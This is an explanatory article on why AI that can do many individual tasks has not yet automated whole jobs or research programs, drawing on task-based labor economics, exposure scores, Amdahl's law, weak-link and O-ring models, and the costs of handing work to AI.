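# The gap between automating individual tasks and automating whole jobs or research programs

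## What does it mean to automate a task, a job or a research program?

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines, and it rarely covers a whole job at once. A machine takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker keeps the rest, and the job changes as a result. Artificial intelligence (AI) has so far followed the same pattern. AI systems now write software functions, draft contract clauses and summarize case files, but the jobs that include these tasks are being automated much more slowly, as are the long lines of investigation that make up scientific research. People who argue about this gap often mean different things by "automated", so it helps to define the terms first.

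*The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (Autor, 2013) defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output" and distinguishes tasks from skills, which are a worker's capabilities for performing tasks. The distinction matters for AI because a model can be very good at arithmetic without ever having reconciled a set of accounts. A job is a bundle of tasks held by one worker, together with responsibility for the result. An occupation groups similar jobs across employers. A research program is a sustained line of research in which people choose questions, run projects and redirect their effort as results arrive.

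Take a bookkeeper at a small wholesale firm. O*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, a profile in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists 28 tasks for this line of work. They boil down to about eight:

- recording and classifying transactions in the ledger
- matching suppliers' invoices with orders
- issuing bills and account statements
- reconciling the ledger with the bank's records and reporting discrepancies
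- taking in cash and checks and banking them
- answering questions about accounts
- preparing the payroll
- completing tax forms and other government filings

The firm also expects the books to be right at the end of the month, and it expects somebody to answer for them if they aren't. These expectations are hard to put on such a list.

### How economists came to describe work as tasks

By the end of the 1990s, economists had plenty of evidence that industries and firms that adopted computers also employed more college-educated workers, a pattern usually called skill-biased technical change. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) addressed the complaint that this term labeled the correlation without explaining it. They proposed looking at work from a "machine's-eye" view, as a series of tasks such as moving an object, performing a calculation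 or resolving a discrepancy, and asking which of these a computer could perform.

Autor and his coauthors based their answer on a distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks. A task is routine in their sense if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. It is nonroutine if people don't understand the rules well enough to write them down as code, however easy the task may feel. Their examples of nonroutine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal check. They argued that computers replaced people in routine tasks and made them more productive in nonroutine ones. In bookkeeping, for example, computers had already taken over much of the calculating, and Autor and his coauthors expected work such as dealing with discrepancies to become more valuable.

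Two of their observations apply directly to AI. A machine can take over a task without doing it the way a person did. Cash machines replaced many of a bank teller's functions, although they could neither verify a signature nor make polite conversation. A job can also change a great deal while keeping its name. Changes in tasks within occupations of the same name accounted for almost half of the shift toward college-educated labor that their model explained.

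The distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks has held up less well. Autor and colleagues drew it for machines that needed written rules, and noted that pattern-recognition software had so far played little part in the computer revolution. AI models now learn from examples, and machines read handwriting and drive through cities. Researchers still use the method of breaking work into tasks and asking who or what performs each one. *Tasks at Work* (2026), for instance, applies it to the range of tasks that go into a smartphone.

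### From a task list to an exposure score

Using this method on a whole economy requires lists of the tasks in each occupation. The US Department of Labor has compiled them since 1939, first in the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and since 1998 in its successor, the Occupational Information Network (O*NET). O*NET collects 277 standard descriptors of occupations in six domains, covering the work and the people who do it, according to QualityInfo's *Data Sources and Limitations for Occupational Skills*. Its task lists are more specific. *Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026) counts roughly 20,000 tasks in more than 900 occupations. O*NET's *Task Ratings* file covers 911 occupations and includes ratings of how important, relevant and frequent the tasks are.

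Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. The best-known way of scoring it comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Human annotators and GPT-4, then a new OpenAI language model, gave each task one of three labels. E1 meant that a chatbot alone could cut the time the task takes by at least half, with no loss of quality. E2 meant that the chatbot alone could not, but software built on top of it could. E0 meant that neither could. The researchers then calculated three scores for each occupation. The low score counts only E1 tasks, the middle score adds E2 tasks at half weight, and the high score counts both in full. Tasks that O*NET designates as core to an occupation count twice as much as supplemental ones.

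For example, suppose that of the bookkeeper's eight tasks, answering questions about accounts is E1, banking cash and checks is E0, and the other six are E2. Suppose also that payroll and tax forms are supplemental and the remaining six tasks are core. The weights then sum to 14. The low score is 2/14, or 0.14, the high score is 12/14, or 0.86, and the middle score is (2 + ½ × 10)/14, or 0.5.

None of these numbers measures how much of the bookkeeper's time the firm could save. If all eight tasks took equal time and the software halved the time on the seven exposed ones, the bookkeeper would still work 56 percent of the old hours. The saving could be larger, since half is only the minimum for an exposed task, and Eloundou and colleagues found in their own checks that the software could do the core part or nearly all of most tasks over the threshold. But their definition of exposure doesn't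 distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that displaces one, and they warned that technical feasibility does not guarantee automation.

The scores also inherit the faults of the lists. One line of the bookkeeper's profile reads "Receive, record, and bank cash, checks, and vouchers", which is three activities, and software might do only the second. Cai and colleagues met this problem so often that they broke O*NET's tasks down into some 16,000 smaller activities before trying to say where AI applies. Another line, "Comply with federal, state, and company policies, procedures, and regulations", is a condition on every other item, so it contains no separate work to automate. Autor also complained that every worker in an occupation gets the same list, and that the list stays fixed while the work changes.

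Choosing who assigns the labels is also a problem. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, a review prepared for the O*NET program, pointed out that people who know a job often don't know what AI can do, and vice versa. Averaging many raters won't remove a blind spot they share. They also objected more broadly to adding up task scores. Performance in a job may not be a simple "sum of its parts", because tasks depend on one another and a total of separate scores loses those dependencies. Of the 19 main studies they reviewed, 16 used O*NET data, so agreement among them is weaker support than it looks. Eloundou and colleagues thought it unclear how far occupations break down into tasks at all, and wrote that their own analysis would be largely invalid if the breakdown misrepresents how people work.

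Exposure scores are still a reasonable first guide to where AI could save time, but they can mislead when people treat them as evidence for something else.

### Four claims that people run together

People discussing AI and work tend to conflate four claims: AI can do a task in a test, people use AI for the task at work, AI does the whole job, and fewer people hold the job. Each claim needs its own evidence, and each can be true without the next being true.

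If an AI model is given a ledger and a bank statement with twelve planted errors and finds all twelve, it can do the task, but the wholesale firm may still not use it. Half the records may be on paper, the firm's accountant may insist that a person sign off on each reconciliation, or the software may cost more than the labor it saves. Cost alone can be decisive. Autor's example was the carmaker Nissan, which relied heavily on industrial robots in Japan but used far fewer in India, where wages were about a tenth as high, although it had the same technology available in both countries.

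If the firm buys the software and the bookkeeper uses it every day for seven of the eight tasks, a record of AI use would show heavy use in the occupation. Yet a person still decides which discrepancies matter, phones the supplier who has billed twice, takes the checks to the bank and takes responsibility for the tax return. End-to-end automation would mean that AI does all the work, from the initial request to an accepted result. Putka and colleagues describe several studies that measure use directly, by matching conversations with chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude or Microsoft's Copilot to O*NET tasks. One of these studies calculated the fraction of an occupation's tasks that appeared in the conversations. That is better evidence of use than any annotator's guess, but a task can appear because somebody asked for advice on it. The logs can also understate use, since firms also use AI in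 ways other than through chatbots.

Most attempts at end-to-end work involve agents, which are AI models that use tools over many steps to reach a goal. An agent might open the bank's records, match the entries and write to a supplier about a missing invoice. A scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, such as access to the ledger, notes on last month's disputes and the firm's rules on who may approve a payment. Any test of an agent tests the model and scaffold together, and the same model can do better or worse with a different scaffold.

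Suppose an agent does all of the firm's bookkeeping, from the first invoice to accounts that the owner accepts, without human help. The bookkeeper may still have a job, because the owner might want someone to chase overdue payments or negotiate with suppliers, perhaps under the old job title. One firm's success with an agent would also have little effect on total employment in the occupation. The United States had about 1.6 million bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks in 2024, according to O*NET OnLine.

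Job losses don't necessarily mean that a job has been automated. A firm with three bookkeepers can let one go because software saves a third of the hours, while the other two still do the parts of the job that the software can't. Firms can also cut bookkeepers because they outsource the work or sales are down. The same O*NET page gives an official projection that the occupation will shrink between 2024 and 2034, but nobody can tell from the projected decline alone how much of it is due to AI.

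### Why a research program is a harder case

A bookkeeper can list most of next March's tasks today, including the ledger, the payroll and the tax forms. The bank's records provide an outside check on whether the books are right.

Compare a group of researchers who want to know why a method for training AI models stops helping as the models get larger. They plan ten experiments. The third shows that the method never helped much and that the apparent gain came from a fault in the measurements. Most of the remaining experiments are now pointless. The group could fix the measurements and start again, drop the question, or investigate whether the same fault has misled other people, which might be the more interesting project. Each choice leads to a different list of tasks, and nobody could have written any of these lists at the start. An exposure score can't be calculated without such a list.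 The list could include "decide what to do next", but like the bookkeeper's line about complying with regulations, that item would look like one task among others while governing all the rest.

Autor gave a general reason to expect people to keep such work for longer. New tasks usually go to workers first, because workers can draw on outside knowledge when something unfamiliar comes up, whereas somebody has to codify a task before it can be automated. That described machines well in 2013, but it is less accurate now that AI models will attempt tasks nobody has codified, sometimes very well. This weakens the argument somewhat, though how much is an empirical question. Automating research also presents a second difficulty. Much research is open-ended, meaning that choosing the approach and judging what counts as an answer are part of the work, and there may be no equivalent of the bank statement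 to check the result against.

The difference is one of degree. A bookkeeper who discovers a fraud has no list of tasks to follow, and some research projects go almost exactly to plan. But a research program that lasts for years will probably change direction several times, and an AI system that can do every task on the current list may or may not be able to decide what the new tasks should be.

The central question is why AI that can do many or most of the tasks in a job or research program doesn't yet do the whole thing, and how long that will last. The answer matters most for research on AI itself, because AI that could do this research could speed up its own improvement. Forecasts of when that will happen rely heavily on evidence about separate tasks. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks in AI research. One thinks the last tenth is like the rest and will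 be automated in a year. The other thinks it consists of choosing the questions and judging the answers, that all the other tasks depend on it, and that people will be doing it for a decade. They therefore disagree about when AI research will run without people and how fast AI will improve in the meantime.

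## Why can the tasks that remain limit the whole job?

Suppose software can do nine-tenths of a bookkeeper's week ten times as fast. The whole week's work then goes a little over five times as fast. Making the software faster can never raise that figure above ten, because the remaining tenth still takes as long as before. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that is based only on how long each task takes. Economists have two models that cover other ways tasks affect each other. In one, a firm may be able to make do with less of one task if it has more of another. In the other, one badly done task may spoil the rest.

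### Counting hours: Amdahl's law

The rule takes its name from Gene Amdahl, a computer architect who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer would help less than people hoped, because part of the work has to run one step at a time. Let s be the share of the original time that an improvement affects, and k the factor by which that share gets faster. The total speed-up is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

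If software can do 90% of the work in a 40-hour week 10 times as fast (s = 0.9, k = 10), those 36 hours shrink to 3.6. The other 4 hours stay the same, so the work takes 7.6 hours, a speed-up of about 5.3. With software that is 100 times as fast, the speed-up is about 9.2. Even if the software were instantaneous, the other 4 hours would remain, so the speed-up can't exceed 10. This limit is 1/(1 − s), which depends only on the share of the work that software can't speed up.

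The 4 hours also become a larger share of the work. They were a tenth of the original week, but they are more than half of the 7.6-hour version and over nine-tenths once the software runs a hundred times as fast. By then, further progress on the tasks that software already does saves very little time.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans asked when that would be good news. A lawyer who spends all day on the remaining tenth can serve up to ten times as many clients. This helps if there are enough clients, but otherwise the firm needs fewer lawyers.

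### Weak links and Baumol's cost disease

Amdahl's law holds the required amount of each task fixed. Economists relax this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). For two tasks, A and B, with equal weight, output is

Y = (½A^((σ−1)/σ) + ½B^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The formula raises the amount of each task to a power, averages the two results, then undoes the power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of the other. If A and B both start at 1, output is 1. The table holds B at 1 while AI multiplies A.

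| σ | 10 times as much A | 100 times as much A | Unlimited A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

When σ is 1 or above, improving A alone can raise output without limit. When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling, and at 0.3 the first tenfold improvement in A brings nearly all the possible gain. (At exactly 0.5, the arithmetic matches Amdahl's law with s = 0.5.) Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call production with σ below 1 a "weak link" function because the scarcest tasks limit the total. In their model, those are the tasks that people still do. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a desktop computer, which has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s but doesn't make its user 100 million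 times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which one.

How much this matters depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculated that if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, GDP would grow by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so automating it perfectly would add about 2 percent to GDP at σ = 0.5 and less than 1 percent at σ = 0.3, the value they prefer. Perfectly automating cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP would raise GDP by just under 20 percent at σ = 0.3 and by 50 percent at σ = 0.5, and would more than triple it at σ = 0.75. In these calculations, the replaced workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining human work and were as productive there, the same production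 function would give a gain of about 48 percent from automating the cognitive work at σ = 0.3.

Jones and Tonetti had two reasons for choosing a low elasticity between tasks. First, economists who estimate the elasticity between capital and labor almost always get figures below 1, and in this model that elasticity is an upper bound on the one between tasks. Second, the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from around 4.3 percent at the end of the 1990s to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously, which is what an elasticity below 1 would produce. But this evidence is about a whole economy, so it is only weak evidence of how easily a wholesale firm could make up for fewer phone calls to suppliers with more frequent reconciliations.

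In 1967 the economist William Baumol described how, over the long run, industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as agriculture, tend to end up with a smaller share of the economy, while industries that improve slowly, perhaps including many services, end up with a larger one. Aghion and colleagues explain this "cost disease" through prices. Automated goods get cheaper, people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, and spending shifts toward everything else. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Similarly, the bookkeeper's 4 hours went from a tenth of the week to more than half because the rest of the work shrank.

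Large parts of the economy can change radically even if the cost disease keeps total growth stagnant, as Coey (2025) pointed out in *Beware arguments from cost disease*. When Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) projected AI's effect on 65 US industries in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, the drag from the cost disease stayed small as long as buyers substituted readily between industries' products, or workers and capital could move freely.

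### When one bad task spoils the rest

A task can also limit a job because somebody does it badly. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, began with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because one of them, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer defined a worker's quality at a task, q, as the share of the product's full value that one can expect to survive the worker's attempt. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who does the task perfectly 95 percent of the time and otherwise ruins the product, or someone who always knocks 5 percent off its value. Expected output is then proportional to the product of all the qualities:

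q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If the quality of each task multiplies, ten tasks done at 0.95 quality give 0.60 of the job's full value. Nine tasks at 0.99 and one at 0.5 give only 0.46, even though the average quality is nearly the same. Making the nine good tasks perfect would raise the result only to 0.50, but raising the weak one to 0.99 would bring it to 0.90.

In this model, quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't do the work of one good chef. Similarly, twenty drafts from an AI model that usually writes mediocre contracts can't replace a good contract, unless one of them happens to be good and someone can pick it out with little effort.

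Multiplication also makes good work on one task more valuable when the others go well. If a person raises the tenth task from 0.5 to 0.99 while the other nine are at 0.95, this adds 0.31 of the product's full value. If machines have brought the other nine to 0.99, the same improvement adds 0.45. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social-science research, quotes a 2015 passage in which Autor draws the same lesson for automation, that the remaining human steps become more valuable when machines make other steps cheaper or more reliable.

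### What the worker does with the freed time

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, combined Kremer's multiplication with a worker who has only so many hours. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through the model in steps. A job has n tasks, and the worker has h hours to divide among them. The quality of each task is the worker's productivity, a, times the hours spent on it. With the hours spread evenly, output is (ah/n)ⁿ. The firm can also rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality, θ. If it automates k tasks, the worker spreads the same h hours over the remaining n − k, and output becomes

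θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

In a simple example, a worker splits a 40-hour week equally among ten tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, with 4 hours giving a quality of 1, and output is the product of the ten qualities. If the firm automates one task with a machine exactly as good as the worker was, the worker can spend 4.4 hours on each of the other nine. Each of those improves by 11 percent, which together multiplies output by 2.6. Output would rise slightly even if the machine did its task only 40 percent as well as the worker used to. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

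That figure looks too good, and it depends on the generous assumption that the last hour spent on a task improves it as much as the first. If quality rose only with the square root of time, the machine would have to be about 62 percent as good as the worker for output to hold steady. If extra time did nothing, the machine would have to be just as good as the worker. Another hour doesn't improve a ledger that already balances, but legal strategy and difficult diagnoses, which are among Gans's examples, probably keep improving for longer.

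With the same numbers, a small improvement in machines can take a firm from automating no tasks to automating several at once. Suppose the original output is worth 1 and each machine costs 4. If machines reach 90 percent of the worker's original quality, the firm loses money however many it rents. At 95 percent, its best choice is to automate five tasks, although automating only one, two or three would still lose money. The number jumps because the time freed by one machine makes the next one more worthwhile. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, finds a similar jump for a different reason. If doing one task keeps a worker good at related ones, workers will keep doing some of the tasks that machines could do, so automating the first few adds little or nothing.

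Pay can rise under partial automation because each hour of the worker's remaining effort adds more to output. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks are complements, meaning that they raise one another's value, as they do here. Their result comes from a model and concerns workers' income more than the number of workers. Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker becomes able to make ten and customers still want only ten calculators a day, the firm will let nine workers go. If lower prices bring in enough new customers, the firm will hire more workers.

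### Which part of the job is left?

In the focus mechanism, the remaining tasks are interchangeable, but some may take years of training and others almost none. Autor and Thompson (2025) argued in *Expertise* that this difference determines how automation affects pay. In their model, everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines haven't taken over. Automating the easy tasks makes the remaining job harder, so fewer people qualify for it, which raises wages and lowers employment. If the expert tasks are automated instead, more people can do what is left, so employment rises and wages fall.

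Computers took over routine tasks from both bookkeeping clerks and inventory clerks. Software took filing and basic arithmetic from bookkeeping and accounting clerks, leaving them with problem-solving. It took tracking and pricing from inventory clerks, leaving them with counting and stocking. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) reports that between 1980 and 2018, wages for bookkeeping and accounting clerks rose by 39 percent while their employment fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 percent while their employment grew by 175 percent. The same pattern held across 303 US occupations.

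The statistical pattern is more convincing than the explanation for it. Autor and Thompson rated a task's expertise by how rare and field-specific the words in its description are, a rough measure that does predict wages. They also acknowledged that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because productivity grew faster than demand for bookkeeping. Their framework also allows automation's effect on a job to change direction over time. In Amazon's warehouses, software first took over much of the thinking, but robots are now taking over the physical work, which could leave fewer, more technical and better-paid jobs.

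AI can also affect workers in the same occupation differently. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, modeled workers who have different mixes of skills and spread any freed time over their remaining tasks. A lawyer whose strength is processing documents loses when AI takes over that task, while a colleague who is good with clients gains. These are projections, but they suggest that even an accurate forecast of an occupation's average wage would be of little use for predicting a particular worker's wage.

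### Getting around the missing task

All of these models start with a list of the tasks a job requires. Firms can change that list, and they can make a lot of money by doing so when one task holds up everything else.

Sometimes firms can drop the task, as banks did with verifying signatures at cash machines. If the wholesale firm's customers switch to electronic payment, nobody has to take checks to the bank. If those trips took 2 of the 4 hours that software couldn't speed up, dropping them cuts the week's work from 7.6 hours to 5.6, for a total speed-up of 7.1 times. If the checks kept coming in, the firm would need software more than 22 times as fast as the bookkeeper to get the same result.

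A firm can also accept a worse result. Kremer noted that "irregular" garments with slight flaws sell at half price, and that restaurants exist at every level of quality. A product that keeps 46 percent of its value can still be worth selling if it costs a tenth as much to make. AI could therefore take over an entire service at the cheap end of a market while more demanding customers keep paying for a person. This depends on mistakes lowering the value gradually. Few owners, for example, would want a cheap tax return that has an even chance of being wrong.

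The most thorough option is to redesign the work so that the difficult task never comes up. Imas mentions "dark warehouses" abroad, which were designed for machines from the start and need very little human labor. A robot may work well there even if it struggles in a building laid out for people. Firms can also regroup the remaining tasks into different jobs. Gans describes a hospital where AI starts reading images. The hospital might combine the radiologist's consultations with oversight of the AI model in one broad job, or give the two to separate specialists. In either case, an estimate that assumes the old job description will miss part of the effect.

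Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, made a version of this objection to Jones and Tonetti. In their model, new ideas come from a single stock and raise productivity across all tasks. In practice, inventors can earn the most by working on the bottleneck, so one would expect them to direct a disproportionate share of their effort there. Coey didn't build an alternative model, and conceded that extensions are far easier to suggest than to work out. But the objection seems right, and it fits Jones and Tonetti's own account of the past fairly well. They estimate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while existing machines went on improving, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. So weak links did hold output back, and firms kept finding ways to mechanize them. The exact percentage is less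 reliable, because Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and the result is sensitive to its answers.

Redesign has limits too. The owner of the wholesale firm can get rid of paper checks, but probably still wants someone to be responsible for the accounts. Better engineering won't remove a task that a customer or the law requires a person to do.

### When AI reaches the last task

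In Amdahl's formula, the ceiling on the total speed-up disappears only when s, the share of the work that AI can do, reaches 1. If AI is a hundred times as fast as a person at the tasks it can do, the total speed-up is 9.2 when those tasks make up 90 percent of the work, 50 at 99 percent, and 100 at 100 percent. If AI is a thousand times as fast, the figures are 9.9, 91 and 1,000. So the faster AI gets at the tasks it can do, the more the total speed-up grows when it takes over the last percent.

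Jones and Tonetti find an even sharper difference between automating most tasks and automating all of them when they look at the economy as a whole. If 5 percent of tasks always need people, infinite productivity on the other 95 percent raises output about 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the last 5 percent. If machines can eventually do everything, growth in their model becomes explosive. Much of the disagreement over how fast automated AI research would go is about whether some tasks will always need people.

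There are reasons to expect the last task in a job to be automated slowly at first and then suddenly. A worker who has handed over nine tasks out of ten can spend a whole week on the tenth instead of half a day. If the extra time helps, the worker will do that task much better than before, and a machine will have to do it better still. But the firm also has the most to gain from automating a task when it is the last one. Imas imagines a firm investing $10 million to automate one task. The firm saves only a little of the worker's time if 19 other tasks still need a person, but it saves the entire wage if this is the only task left.

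Jobs built around very few tasks start out close to full automation. Imas's example is long-haul trucking, where driving is most of the job and other people often do the loading and logistics. A management consultant may have a higher exposure score and still be safer, because clients, colleagues and judgment calls remain after AI has done the slides. Most occupations are more like the consultant's. Freund and Mann used a language model to estimate how workers divide their time among 38 kinds of task, and found that a single kind takes up more than half of it in only 2 percent of occupations. Having a mix of tasks protects a job only as long as AI can't do all of them. Gans notes that pay becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible prospect, because the worker's contribution may be more valuable than ever but the firm has a better alternative to paying for it.

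## When does automating one more task pay off?

When a firm gives one of a worker's tasks to AI, somebody has to explain what the firm wants, provide the background, check the result and fix any errors. Much of this work didn't exist when one person did everything, and it can take longer than the task itself.

Say the bookkeeper takes 60 minutes to reconcile the ledger with the bank's records, and an AI model takes 5. The bookkeeper still spends 10 minutes exporting the records and explaining how the firm treats part payments, 20 minutes checking the matches and 10 minutes correcting them. Adding these 40 minutes to the model's 5, the reconciliation takes 45 minutes instead of 60. The model is twelve times as fast, but the firm saves only a quarter of the time, and an instantaneous model would save just 5 minutes more.

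The next task is to write up the discrepancies for the owner. Suppose it also takes 60 minutes by hand or 5 with AI, again with 40 minutes of hand-offs.

| Who does what | Work by hand | AI | Hand-offs | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper does both tasks | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| AI reconciles, bookkeeper writes | 60 | 5 | 40 | 105 |
| AI does each task separately | 0 | 10 | 80 | 90 |
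| AI does both in one go | 0 | 10 | 40 | 50 |

If the firm automates the second task separately, it saves another 15 minutes. If AI does both tasks together, automating the second saves another 55 minutes, because the bookkeeper gives instructions once and checks once.

Automating two tasks together can save time even when automating either one alone would not. Suppose each task takes 60 minutes by hand, and an attempt with AI takes 45 minutes for one task or 50 for both. AI gets each task right three times out of four, and a failure means starting over. Automating one task then takes 60 minutes on average (45 ÷ 0.75), which saves nothing. Automating both takes about 89 minutes (50 ÷ 0.75²), 31 fewer than by hand.

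In software, the work of checking code already offsets some of the gains from AI. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains didn't fully carry through to the firms' software output. With AI agents, the obstacle was code review, in which programmers check one another's changes. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision.

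### One check for several tasks

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, built a model around the saving from shared hand-offs. In the model, a firm has to complete a fixed sequence of steps, which most economists would call tasks. A person can do a step by hand or have AI do it and check the result, or AI can do the step and pass its output straight to another AI step without a human check. A chain is a run of AI steps with a single check at the end. Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI could do the middle three steps as a chain, with the data scientist checking only the report.

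If prompting the AI and checking the last step takes t minutes, and AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the chain costs on average

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

minutes of human time, because the person tries again until an attempt succeeds. The probabilities multiply as the qualities do in Kremer's O-ring model, but here a failure costs another attempt and doesn't spoil the product.

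One result is that AI may take over a step that a person does better. Demirer and colleagues give these numbers for three consecutive steps, which one can read as minutes:

| Step | By hand | Prompting and checking AI once | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the firm considers each step separately, only the third is worth giving to AI, and the sequence takes 35.4 minutes. Having AI do all three steps in a chain takes 15.6 minutes, even though AI fails at the second step 70 percent of the time. The chain needs about four attempts on average, but each takes only the 4 minutes needed to prompt the AI and check the final output. If a person did the second step, the firm would also have to spend time on the long first step again.

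This generously assumes that the person can spot a mistake in any of the steps by looking at the last one, in the same 4 minutes. A well-written list of discrepancies can easily come from a bad reconciliation, and the bookkeeper might have to redo much of the work to find out. Demirer and colleagues point out that chaining still helps even if every extra step makes the check longer, as long as the extra checking takes less time than handling the step separately. That condition probably holds for a program with good automatic tests, but is less likely to hold for a legal brief, where somebody has to read the cases.

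The order of the steps matters too. In another of their examples, a workflow has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that don't. If they alternate, the firm does best to use no AI, and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two suitable steps are side by side, AI does both and the total falls to 24.2 minutes. An exposure score would be the same in both cases. In *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, Burnham describes a similar contrast between lecturers and tutors. A lecturer prepares material in advance, which leaves room for a chain of AI steps, while a tutor goes back and forth with a student throughout.

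### Why better AI can seem to make no difference

Automating a chain of steps becomes worthwhile only once AI is reliable enough at all of them, so steady improvement in AI can bring very uneven savings. Demirer and colleagues show this with an example of two steps that take 14 minutes by hand. AI quality, q, ranges from 0 to 1, and the AI succeeds at the easy step with probability q and at the hard step with probability q¹¹.

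The firm doesn't use AI until quality reaches 0.5. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it uses AI only for the easy step, and the total time falls slowly to 10.3 minutes. Above 0.92, it chains both steps, and the total drops toward 4 minutes as quality approaches 1. The last 0.08 of improvement saves more time than all the progress before it. Someone who watched the firm while quality rose from 0.6 to 0.9 could reasonably but wrongly conclude that better models no longer helped.

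All of this describes the short run, in which jobs and wages are fixed and the firm only decides where to use AI. In the long run, the firm can also change which tasks make up each job. Demirer and colleagues assume that a worker's wage reflects every skill the job requires, so a firm with broad jobs pays for skills that go unused most of the time. A university pays a professor's wage even while the professor wipes the board. It could hire someone cheaper to wipe it, but the lecture would have to stop while the professor found that person and explained what to do.

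AI could make jobs either broader or narrower. If a chain of automated steps leaves a worker with only a result to check, the job needs less skill and is easier to combine with other work. But AI can also write hand-off notes, which makes it easier to split work between people. Demirer and colleagues therefore don't predict whether jobs will broaden or narrow. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* offers a more specific rule: automation splits a job when the machine has standardized interfaces, and tends to widen it when running the machine requires the worker's knowledge of the context.

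### Do people already use AI in chains?

To test the short-run model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which steps AI could do, which steps people use it for, and what order the steps come in. They took the first from the exposure labels of Eloundou and colleagues and the second from Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude. O*NET doesn't put an occupation's tasks in order, so they had a language model, GPT-5-mini, do it. They also used a catalog of business processes from the American Productivity & Quality Center, in which practitioners had put the steps in order. The catalog has 13,482 steps in 525 groups.

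Their first finding was that AI steps cluster. The average run of consecutive AI steps was 1.45 steps in the O*NET data and 1.16 in the business processes. Both figures were higher than in 1,000 random reshufflings, but averages this low mean that long chains are rare.

The second finding is that people were more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the one immediately before or after. In the O*NET data, the difference was about 11 percentage points, shrinking to between 4 and 6 points in comparisons within similar occupations or similar kinds of activity. That is still sizable, since people used AI for only 13 percent of tasks. Using AI for a task two places away made no clear difference in these comparisons.

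The evidence for the third finding, that scattered AI-ready steps reduce the use of AI, is mixed. In the business processes, with the share of exposed steps held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in how scattered they were was associated with a decrease of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps for which people used AI. In the O*NET data, the estimates ranged from −0.01 to −0.09, and none differed reliably from zero. Demirer and colleagues think the effect appears only where the order of the steps is well recorded. They may be right, but the business data are also limited, because each step took its AI label from the O*NET task with the most similar wording, and only 4 percent of steps were labeled as using AI.

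Even the two clearer findings are only indirect evidence of chains. Researchers can tell from conversation records that people use Claude for neighboring tasks, but not whether they check its output from one task before using it in the next. Neighboring tasks also tend to be similar, so people may use Claude for both just because it suits both.

### When one task prepares a worker for the next

Hand-offs are one reason the first automated task can save so little. Another, which *Workflows and Automation* describes, is that doing one task can make a worker faster at the next. Philip Trammell, who wrote the paper, gives an example in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes. A programmer spends half the time writing code and half debugging it. A language model that took over the writing would save less than half the programmer's time, because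 people debug their own code faster than somebody else's.

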